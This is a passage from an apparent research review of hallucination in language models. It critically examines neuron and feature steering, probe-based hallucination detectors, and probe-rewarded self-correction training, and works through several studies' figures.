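Pushing Qwen in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, but answers that had been correct stayed correct. Kazei takes this to mean that the direction controls how an answer begins and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The result fits the Haiku experiments, but it is a weak test of whether refusals hide knowledge. All the refused questions were about events after the training data ended, so the model had little knowledge of them.

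### Neurons linked to over-compliance

Researchers can also start from wrong answers and work back to the parts of the network most active when a model gives them, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did at Tsinghua University in *H-Neurons*. They studied neurons, which are individual units inside a feed-forward network, rather than features, which are directions that may combine many units.

They put trivia questions to each model ten times at temperature 1. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. This selection excludes errors that depend on the luck of sampling. For each neuron, they then measured

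contribution = (length of the vector that the neuron adds) / (length of the layer's whole output)

They averaged this ratio over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over all the others. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the answer tokens of wrong responses, with a penalty that forced most of its weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons", which made up between about 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

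In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, these classifiers identified hallucinations on trivia questions with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine, the H-Neuron classifiers were 97 percent accurate in Llama-3.3-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B they were 43 percent accurate, which was worse than the classifiers that used random neurons.

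The classifiers also worked on the base models, and training as an assistant changed most of the selected neurons relatively little. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons acquire their role during pretraining. This is consistent with the Gemma result, where features from the base model affected refusals in the chat model.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers multiplied their activity by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They measured how often the models

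- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- followed a misleading text
- gave up a right answer when the user doubted it
- complied with a harmful request

All four rates generally rose as the factor increased, but not steadily; in the smallest model, one rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth or safety. Under that interpretation, a model that invents an answer is doing much the same thing as one that gives in when a user doubts its answer.

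The slope averaged about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, as the measure suggests, switching the neurons off lowers the rates by only two or three points on average.

A large reduction in over-compliance would not necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. In the test with a misleading text, the researchers asked the models to answer from that text and counted answers that followed it as compliance. Under Bang and colleagues' definitions, an answer that contradicts the text is an intrinsic hallucination, so switching off the neurons could reduce over-compliance but increase intrinsic hallucinations. None of the four tests measures how often the models answer ordinary questions incorrectly. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough, because a remedy must also keep the model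 useful.

### An independent test of the H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured accuracy on ordinary questions. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using a simpler way of labelling responses. Their classifiers selected between two and nine neurons each. In Gemma, the classifiers detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of general web questions.

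The researchers then switched the neurons off or doubled their activity. As a control, they did the same kind of test with random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of right answers in percent:

| Model and questions | Off | Unchanged | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

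Accuracy fell slightly in both models, whether the neurons were switched off or doubled. The drop from switching them off was statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take it as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect. But in the trivia test, changing random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much. A remedy should also raise accuracy, not lower it.

The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the grading counted refusals as wrong answers. Accuracy would fall if the model refused more often, as the over-compliance account predicts, even if it made fewer false statements. Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would show which caused the drop.

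The selection procedure seems to pick a few representative neurons from a larger group. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons chosen across three datasets were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that only partly overlapped. Kazei similarly found several directions that start a refusal.

Cavus and colleagues and Kazei both tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their tests don't show how well the results hold in much larger ones. The original studies found weaker effects in their larger models, which is a reason for caution.

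### What familiarity could do to the error rate

An invented example shows how much a perfect familiarity signal could help. Suppose a user asks a model 100 questions. For 40 of them, the model recognises the name and has the fact. For 20, it recognises the name but lacks the fact, as may have happened with Karpathy. For the other 40, it neither recognises the name nor has the fact. Without steering, the model answers all 60 questions about familiar names and guesses wrongly on 10 of the 40 about unfamiliar names.

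| Intervention | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| "Known" feature added everywhere | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| All unfamiliar names declined | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| "Unknown" feature added everywhere, at full effect | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Declining every unfamiliar name removes 10 wrong answers and lowers the conditional error from 43 to 33 percent. The 20 errors about familiar names remain because the signal depends on the name, not on the fact being asked about. Adding the "unknown" feature on every question removes those errors too, but also every right answer.

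The experiments on Gemma resemble the last row more than the third. Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" feature to every question in the test, whether or not the model would have declined anyway. In one of their examples, adding the feature also made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. A near-total refusal rate shows that the feature can control whether the model answers, but not that it predicts which answers would be wrong.

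The number of right answers never exceeds 40 in the table because the example assumes that steering doesn't improve recall. That assumption could be wrong. The "known" feature increases attention to the name, so it might help a model retrieve a fact that it stored but failed to recall. The refusal tests could not show this because they counted refusals, not right answers. The Gemma tests also used only names for which the model had got every fact wrong.

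## Trials of steering as a remedy for hallucination

To test whether steering reduces hallucination, researchers have to steer a model while it answers and then grade the answers. The refusal tests on Gemma did not do this. In some trials that did, steered models gave more true answers, but in one trial on seven models, steering corrected no wrong answers. Differences in the questions and scoring probably explain as much of this disagreement as differences in the steering.

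### Inference-time intervention

The best-known method is inference-time intervention (ITI), from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). The idea is to find a direction associated with factually correct statements and push the model's activations along it during generation. The researchers tested the method on Meta's LLaMA and on two chat models built from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. ITI needs access to the model's internal activations and a set of questions with answers labelled true or false. It has three steps:

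1. Fit a probe to each attention head, so that the probe tells true answers from false ones by the head's output.
2. Choose the heads whose probes do this best.
3. While the model writes, add a "truth" direction to the output of each chosen head.

If x is a head's output, the third step replaces it with

x' = x + a·v

where v is the truth direction for that head and a sets the strength. The probe doesn't have to supply v. As Huang notes, some methods use the probe only to choose the heads, and add the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

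According to figures Huang gives from the original paper, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 30.5 to 42.3 percent. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text unrelated to the test questions, raising its cross-entropy on that text from 2.16 to 2.41. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The increase means that the geometric mean of p fell from about 11.5 to 9.0 percent.

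Each pair of numbers applies to a single steering strength, a. A larger a pushes the model harder towards the truth direction but also distorts its other computations more, so both the gain and the loss of general ability would change at a different strength. Huang recommends measuring a method at several strengths and comparing the gains at a fixed loss of general ability.

The researchers split the data in half, prepared the method on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves (two-fold cross-validation). The test questions were therefore new to the method, but they were of the same kind as the questions used to find the direction. A separate test is needed to determine whether the direction also works on other topics.

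### How refusals can look like true answers

TruthfulQA counts refusals as true, so a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer. The combined score for truth and informativeness should remove this advantage, but whether it does depends on how it is calculated. Refusals add nothing if the score counts only answers that are both true and informative, but they can raise it if the score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones.

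Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, 305 of them correctly. Steering then makes it reply "I have no comment" to 295 of the questions it used to get wrong, and changes nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 305 | 305 |
| True but uninformative | 0 | 295 |
| False | 695 | 400 |
| Share true | 30.5% | 60.0% |
| Share informative | 100% | 70.5% |
| Product of the two shares | 30.5% | 42.3% |

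The product rises from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, exactly as much as ITI's score, with no additional right answers. Even if the model declined 28 percent of the questions at random, rather than only questions it would have answered wrongly, the product would rise to about 36 percent, while the number of right answers would fall from 305 to about 220.

I chose the numbers in the table to match, so they are not evidence that ITI works by adding refusals. But a combined score is hard to interpret without its two components. The components showed that DoLa made LLaMA-33B decline less often and give more false answers.

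The reason a steered model declines to answer also matters. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on abstention under three headings: unclear questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values. Its examples of steering for abstention concern the third, in which a model refuses a request because it might cause harm. A vector that strengthens this kind of refusal could raise a truthfulness score even if the refusals did not depend on what the model knows.

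### Edits that depend on the hidden state

ITI adds the same vectors whether the model is about to give a right answer or a wrong one. Many later methods adapt the edit to the hidden state. Huang's review lists 48 works on controlling internal states, 29 of them from 2026, though he notes that this partly reflects the review's emphasis.

The simplest adaptation is to vary the strength. The edit is then a(h)·v, where a(h) might be zero when a probe finds nothing wrong. This protects some right answers, but every edit still pushes in the same direction. To change the direction as well, a method needs several vectors with separate strengths:

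h' = h + a_1(h)·d_1 + a_2(h)·d_2 + … + a_r(h)·d_r

Huang points out that a method that constructs the steering vector v from many directions, but then varies only its strength, still moves the hidden state along a single line.

Other methods rotate the hidden state within a plane, which keeps its length unchanged. This avoids one problem of the Gemma experiments, in which the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. A rotation can still change the output for tokens unrelated to the intended property.

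Researchers have also extended steering to diffusion language models, which predict many positions of a text in parallel and revise them over a series of steps. *TRACESTEER* (2026) computes a new edit at each step from the previous prediction and the current hidden states. It adjusts the edit's influence according to how uncertain the prediction is and how far along the revision is.

A signal that controls the steering strength can be wrong. If a method steers only when the model is uncertain, it does not correct confident errors. If it pulls each hidden state back towards a reference, it may undo a deviation that was leading to the right answer.

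### Adaptive Activation Cancellation

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, treat hallucination as noise in the hidden state and try to subtract it. They fit a probe at every layer to distinguish hallucinated from truthful examples and choose the layer where the probe works best. They then select the 50 entries of that layer's hidden state with the largest probe weights in the direction of hallucination. For each entry j, they record a baseline b_j, the value that 80 percent of truthful examples fall below.

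During generation, the probe estimates the probability c that the current state belongs to a hallucination. If c is above 0.45, the method reduces the entries that exceed their baseline:

h_j' = h_j − 0.9 × c × max(h_j − b_j, 0)

For example, if c = 0.8, h_j = 2.0 and b_j = 1.5, the excess is 0.5 and the method subtracts 0.36. Entries below their baseline don't change, and neither do the thousands of entries outside the selected 50.

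The gains were small. Of 100 TruthfulQA questions, the number on which LLaMA 3-8B ranked a correct option first rose from 29 to 33. Even if the method corrected four answers and spoiled none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. DoLa gained eight questions in the same comparison.

The two smaller models each answered one fewer question correctly. Yocam and colleagues set these results aside because the models started close to chance. But one of them, Phi-3-mini, started at 29 percent, the same as LLaMA 3-8B, whose gain they count as a success. They also state that, of the methods they tested, only this one improved accuracy in all three models. That claim refers to a separate classification test, in which the two larger models each gained 0.7 percentage points, or one example out of the 150 used for evaluation (a quarter of the 600 examples).

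Yocam and colleagues report a selectivity of 5.94 for their method in LLaMA 3-8B, compared with 1.69 for ITI. Selectivity is the drop in the probe's confidence on hallucinated examples divided by the change on truthful ones. The method alters the entries that the probe weights most heavily, so the probe's confidence is bound to change. Even so, its average confidence on hallucinated examples fell only from 0.770 to 0.752. The score also doesn't show whether the model's output changed.

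The method reportedly causes no measurable loss of capability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 21.07 in LLaMA 3-8B, and the model's score on the MMLU exam stayed at 42 percent. But the perplexity test used only 80 sentences and the exam only 100 questions. Even if none of the 100 answers changed, up to about 3 percent could change in a larger test. The method also intervenes only when the probe is triggered, so perplexity may have stayed the same because the method rarely intervened on those sentences. That would be a good property, but it would not show that the edits are harmless when they occur.

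Steering has shown little promise in medicine so far. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the neurons linked to hallucination in MedGemma, or doubled their activations, the model answered slightly fewer biomedical questions correctly.

### Speech recognition

Steering has had a clearer success in speech recognition, where hallucination means detecting speech in a recording that contains none. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, then pushed the 100 features that best predicted false detections in the opposite direction. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper classified as speech fell from 0.37 to 0.11 on average, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Steering three times as strongly almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4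 percent. Aparin and colleagues inferred false detections from Whisper's own estimate of whether a recording contains speech, and did not count invented words in transcripts. The task is also easier than answering questions, because the model doesn't have to recall a fact and the right response to noise is to write nothing.

### A trial without a single correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) tested whether a direction that detects wrong answers can also correct them. They asked seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B, 500 trivia questions. They recorded the hidden states just before the first word of each answer and at the next few tokens, and fitted probes to predict whether the answer would be wrong.

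The researchers computed the difference between the models' average internal states for right and wrong answers. They added this vector at the last position before the answer, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tested seven models at six strengths, three in each direction, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations.

The probes did carry some information about errors, but less than the probabilities that the models gave to their own answers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers in three of the models:

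| Model | Probe | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The gap for Pythia-6.9B is 0.101, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.157. Confidence beat the probe in all five larger models. However, a probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, while the confidence measure requires a finished answer.

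Roy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why steering failed to correct wrong answers. The direction may accompany wrong answers without causing them, or the edit may have been the wrong size or in the wrong place. They acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two. They argue that nobody should rely on this kind of steering without testing it on the model in question.

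That advice is sound, but the result doesn't extend to steering in general. The main experiment changed one position in one layer, while ITI changes several attention heads as the model writes. Six of the seven models were base models without training as assistants, and all seven date from 2024 or earlier. Several were probably too small to have stored many of the answers, and GPT-2 Small got only 13 percent of the questions right.

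Roy and colleagues also gave no credit for partial success, counting an answer as corrected only if it matched the reference answer after minor clean-up. If steering had made Qwen reply "I don't know" to every question it used to get wrong, the correction rate would still have been zero, even though those false answers would be gone.

A result of exactly zero corrections is surprising. Qwen got about 180 of the 500 questions wrong, and even random changes to its hidden state should occasionally produce a right answer. Roy and colleagues also repeated the experiment with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and again found no corrections. If each of the 180 wrong answers had only a 2 percent chance of coming out right when sampled again, the chance of no corrections would be 0.98^180, or less than 3 percent.

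The edit may have been too weak to change the answers, or it may have damaged the text so badly that no answer could match. The correction rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but counting how many answers changed, how many became refusals and how many right answers became wrong would. It would also help to confirm that the same software can steer these models towards something easy, such as a different topic.

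### When steering can correct an answer

Steering usually adds the same vector whatever the question, and no single vector can supply the right answers to thousands of different questions. When the vector v is added after the last layer, the logit of token i changes by a·(w_i·v), which is the same for every question. A vector that raises the logit of "Oasis" in answers about the Boardwalk club therefore also raises it in answers about the capital of France.

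An edit at an earlier layer can have different effects on different questions, because later layers combine it with the rest of the hidden state. For example, it might make attention heads attend more strongly to a name, as the "known" feature did in Gemma. But the fact still has to come from the model, so a general truth direction can correct an answer only if the model has encoded the right answer somewhere.

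Calderon and colleagues found that models encode many facts that they fail to state. Simhi and colleagues tested adding a request for factual answers, which helped with some of these facts but almost never with facts that the model lacked. Steering should have the same limit, since neither method supplies new facts.

How hard a stored fact is to recover depends on where recall fails. Suppose the right answer is "Oasis", but the model gives it a logit of 2.8 and gives "Blur" 3.0. Steering then only has to raise "Oasis" by more than 0.2 relative to "Blur". If the attention heads never retrieved the name from the earlier layers, however, its logit may be no higher than that of any other band. In that case, steering has to act before or during retrieval rather than near the end of the network.

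If the model never learned a fact, steering can at best make it decline to answer. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a model steered away from one wrong date usually gives another. The refusal experiments on Gemma and Qwen are therefore more relevant to such questions than ITI is.

This limit may explain part of the difference between ITI and the trial by Roy and colleagues. For the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, a model was probably trained on both the false claim and its correction, so steering can help by making the correction more likely. Trivia questions ask for a particular name or date, which a small model may not have learned. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two trials also differ in their models, edits and scoring.

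One could test this by sorting the wrong answers before steering into errors on facts the model has stored and other errors, using the method of either Calderon and colleagues or Simhi and colleagues. Steering should then correct a substantial share of the errors on stored facts and hardly any of the others. An average over all the errors would hide this difference. For example, if steering corrected 40 percent of the errors on stored facts and none of the rest, it would correct 24 of 100 wrong answers in a model that had stored the facts for 60 of them, but only 4 of 100 in a model that had stored the facts for 10.

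Research on truth directions provides some evidence that steering can change which of two available claims a model prefers. Huang describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark moved a model's hidden states along a truth direction, both from true to false and from false to true, and measured the effect on how the model labelled given statements. Success at labelling doesn't imply success at answering trivia questions, which requires the model to produce a claim rather than judge one it is given.

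### Counting repairs and harm

An overall rise in accuracy can also hide new errors. Huang proposes comparing each answer with and without the edit. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong. Take two imaginary edits to a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right:

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
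| Wrong answers that become right | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Right answers that become wrong | 2 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Repair rate | 20% | 60% |
| Harm rate | 3% | 30% |
| Right answers afterwards | 66 | 66 |

Both edits raise accuracy from 60 to 66 percent. Edit A leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Edit B makes almost a third of the previously correct answers wrong, but it also corrects a large share of the wrong ones, which suggests that the model has many facts that it doesn't normally state. If a reliable detector could restrict edit B to wrong answers, edit B would be more useful than edit A.

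Trials of steering need to report refusals separately. Otherwise, a grader has to count refusals as right or wrong, and that choice alone can determine whether steering appears to succeed or fail.

Huang also suggests examining the model's hidden states before deciding whether to intervene. In some runs, the hidden state may deviate from its expected path in the middle layers and still lead to the right answer. An edit that corrects every such deviation could restore the expected path but turn right answers into wrong ones. Researchers could test for this by identifying the runs that recover without help, then applying the same edit to them and to similar runs that don't recover.

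### When the label of a feature misleads

Researchers who steer with sparse autoencoders often choose a feature by its label and check that label by steering at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show that a label confirmed at one strength can be wrong at others. They studied how three small chat models talk about themselves and did not measure hallucination, but the finding matters for any remedy that relies on a feature labeled as admitting ignorance.

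In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active in disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model about its identity and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer:

| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was strengthened or weakened. If the label described what the feature does, strengthening it should have kept the disclaimers or added more. At +500, the model often described itself as "deep in contemplation" and no longer disclaimed having thoughts. Steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B replaced disclaimers with statements about what "we" could do. Gemma's text stayed as fluent as before, so a general breakdown of the model can't explain its change.

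The Qwen text at +500 was often poor. Only 12 of 96 answers had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual checks for very short answers, repeated words and long runs of the same character detected no problems. Researchers who rely on these checks in a hallucination trial could therefore mistake a loss of content for a gain in truth. As in the list experiment by Ivgi and colleagues, repetitive text makes fewer new claims and so has fewer chances to be wrong.

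Suppressing several features at once can cause damage that tests of single features don't reveal. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three features in Qwen at moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes where the ingredients should be. Such placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 answers when the researchers instead used random vectors that distorted the hidden state by about the same amount.

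Five other sets of three features, of matching size and arrangement, produced no placeholders in 360 answers, though all five damaged the text in other ways. The type of damage therefore depends on which features are combined, as well as on the size of the edit. This is a concern for methods that change many parts of the hidden state together, such as Adaptive Activation Cancellation, which changes 50 entries.

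### Comparisons with simpler methods

Steering is worth the extra effort only if it outperforms simpler methods. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which simple baselines outperformed steering with sparse autoencoders. AxBench tests steering in general, so its result may not hold for hallucination. But a trial that compares a steered model only with the unsteered model omits the alternatives that most users would try first.

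A better prompt is an obvious alternative to steering. The request for factual answers that Simhi and colleagues used requires no access to the model's hidden states and no search for a layer or a strength. Steering adds effort and risk without a benefit if it corrects the same errors as such a prompt, but the two could work together if they correct different errors. Testing this requires running the model with neither method, with each alone, and with both.

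The comparison should also include the work of preparing the edit. Adding a vector takes almost no time, but finding it can require labelled examples and a long search over layers and strengths. Huang counts this preparation separately from the resources needed to use a method. ITI, for instance, leaves the model's weights unchanged but still requires training probes.

### Predicting side effects before steering

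Developers usually discover a feature's side effects by steering with it and looking for damage. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether these effects can be predicted before steering. He sampled 300 features from each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and added each feature's direction at the last token of a range of texts.

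The first measure was stability, or how consistently a feature changes the logits. For each text, Duan calculated the cosine of the angle between the change in the logits and the feature's average change. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The second measure was collateral spread, the number of other features that changed noticeably in a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

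He then tried to predict both from statistics available before any steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and how strongly the feature directly affects the logits. These predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. The most useful statistic in GPT-2 Small was closeness to other directions, but in Llama 3.1 8B the direct effect on the logits was the best guide to collateral spread.

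Duan also tested the predictions on new texts, using them to select from features he had not used to fit the predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the features he expected to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread than those he expected to be messy. In Llama, the features he expected to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread (0.209 compared with 0.281) but were no more stable. Their average stability, ignoring sign, was only 0.22, so the same edit had very different effects on different texts.

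Duan made only small edits to single features and did not grade any answers for truth. His measurements still help to explain why one steering vector may correct some answers and spoil others. They also suggest that developers can screen out some bad features with little computation, but will have to repeat the screening for each model and each autoencoder. When Duan used an autoencoder with four times as many features on the same Llama model, the side effects remained predictable, but choosing features by these predictions became less reliable.

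## Using internal features to train a model or trigger a check

Features can also be useful without steering. A probe's reading can stop the model or make it recheck a claim, or it can supply a reward during training. In trials, both uses have reduced the number of false claims but have seldom replaced a false claim with the right fact.

### An alarm for invented names and dates

A long answer about a court case may mix dozens of real and invented names, dates and citations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark the invented ones while the model is still writing.

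For training, the researchers needed long answers with the errors marked. They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and created LongFact++ by adding about ten times as many new ones, including questions about biographies and court cases and requests for academic references. Five open models answered at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, so random sampling probably caused few of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, numbers and references in the answers and searched the web for each. Any it couldn't confirm counted as hallucinations.

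These labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, Claude caught 81 percent of them, but it also flagged 16 percent of the details it checked in the unaltered text. Even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes when tested against these labels.

The simplest probe is linear. For token i, with hidden state h_i from a layer near the end of the model, it calculates

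p_i = σ(w·h_i + b)

Training determines w and b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The score of a name or date is the highest p_i among its tokens, because the error may be in only some of them, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version of the probe is trained together with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that make errors easier to detect. The adapters can alter what the model writes, but a penalty for departing from the original token probabilities keeps the change small.

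The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, with semantic entropy for comparison:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The trivia figures are inflated because the test kept only questions that the model got right on all five tries or wrong on all five. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the token probabilities did slightly better on trivia than the linear probe (0.94 vs. 0.92). Roy and colleagues also found that a model's confidence beat their probes on trivia. The case for probes is stronger in long answers, where high entropy may reflect uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about any fact.

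Even there, the probe makes many mistakes. When set to flag 10 percent of the real details, the probe with adapters caught 72 percent of the invented ones in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers. In an answer with 40 real details and 10 invented ones, it would catch about 7 of the invented details and wrongly flag 4 of the real ones. It also mainly detects invented details, so it can miss a false connection between two real ones.

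A probe fitted to one model worked almost as well on text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe therefore can't depend only on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, and it may partly measure whether a claim fits what the reading model has learned. This would explain why the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may have learned facts that the reading model hasn't. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a sentence in their long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. The hidden states evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the models' answers to this question.

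### What the alarm costs in right answers

Obeso and colleagues then connected the alarm to the model's output. While a model answered questions from SimpleQA, the system watched the score of each token. If any score passed 0.5, it stopped the answer and returned "I don't know". The following counts per 100 questions are calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
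|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 → 10 | 55 → 9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 → 3 | 24 → 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 → 2 | 54 → 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 → 1 | 75 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 1 | 8 → 1 |

The alarm did much better than chance. If Llama-3.3-70B had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have kept about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones. But each model lost roughly half or more of its right answers, and the 70B model was still wrong on half the questions it answered. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect accurate and helpful answers.

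Stopping the answer is a crude response when internal features indicate a possible hallucination. The system could instead prompt the model to recheck the claim, and training could make the model better at rechecking.

### Training a model to correct itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google's chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT in *Features as Rewards*. All seven authors work at Goodfire, which stands to gain from a good result. Its business is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

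Prasad and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding truth normally requires looking up every claim in every response. Prasad and colleagues had an AI grader do this only once, for a fixed set of answers. They then trained probes to predict the grader's judgments and used the probes' outputs to set the rewards.

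First, Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions from LongFact++. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the grader, checked about five million claims in these answers with a web search. A typical answer contained 65 claims, of which Gemini marked about 15 as unsupported. The researchers used this material to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states:

1. The first finds where each checkable claim begins and ends.
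2. The second estimates whether the claim is a hallucination (AUROC 0.94).
3. The third estimates whether a correction has replaced the error with a true statement (0.88).
4. The fourth estimates whether a retraction has withdrawn the right part of the claim (0.88).

When the second probe's estimate reaches 0.7, the system presents the claim to Gemma in a separate prompt as a student's claim that a grader has flagged, and instructs Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. In one example, Gemma first wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to seven.

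Untrained Gemma corrected few errors, even when they were pointed out. Of the claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported, Gemma maintained 39 percent, retracted 13 percent and tried to correct 48 percent. Only 15 percent of the attempted corrections worked, so it fixed about 7 percent of the errors.

During training, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of Gemma from before this training then processed each response, and the third or fourth probe scored it from the copy's hidden states. The copy also generated a written judgment of whether the response was readable and specific. An unreadable response lost 0.2 points, and a vague one earned nothing. A retraction could earn only about two thirds as much as a correction, and an automatic adjustment pushed the mix towards 60 percent corrections and 40 percent retractions.

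Gemma learned to retract errors before it learned to fix them. Of the errors that the alarm caught, it correctly retracted 50 percent and fixed under 3 percent after 60 training steps. After all 360 steps, it retracted 36 percent and fixed 17 percent. The total hardly changed, so the later training mostly replaced retractions with fixes.

In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded Gemma based on its own written ratings of its corrections, and it began to hallucinate more.

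### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 new questions. Each time the system flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma wrote 32 responses that maintained, retracted or corrected it. The system chose the most common type of response, then used the probes to pick the best one of that type. If that was a correction or retraction, the system inserted it straight after the doubtful claim, and Gemma continued from there.

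The average number of unsupported claims per answer, calculated from the three published runs, shows what each part contributes:

| System | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful corrections and retractions | 7.4 |

The last row leaves out about 3.1 errors per answer that Gemma later fixed or retracted, and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed. The fall from 17.5 to 7.4 is the reported 58 percent reduction. Running the trained model without the probes would give only the first step, a 10 percent reduction. The inserted corrections add another 35 percentage points by making later claims more accurate, and repairing individual errors adds the remaining 13.

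More than half of the benefit doesn't require training. When the researchers gave untrained Gemma the same alarm and inserted its own corrections, hallucinations fell by 31 percent, compared with 57 percent for the trained system with a single response. Choosing among 32 responses added little to the trained system, but selection helped untrained Gemma more. Using the probes to choose among 256 responses raised the share of detected errors that Gemma fixed or retracted from 17 to 34 percent. Using Gemma's own written ratings raised it to only 22 percent.

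The large effect on later claims makes sense if early errors lead to further ones, as in the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues observed. A correction can stop the model from building on a mistake and may also make it more careful. Making fewer claims explains only a little of the improvement. Answers with inserted corrections averaged 59 claims, compared with 64 for untrained Gemma, while the share of unsupported claims fell from 28 to 16 percent.

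All the answers came from sampling at a temperature of 1. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens, much as a lower temperature does, and this could account for some of the 10 percent. Running Gemma as it was before the reinforcement learning, with greedy decoding, would test this.

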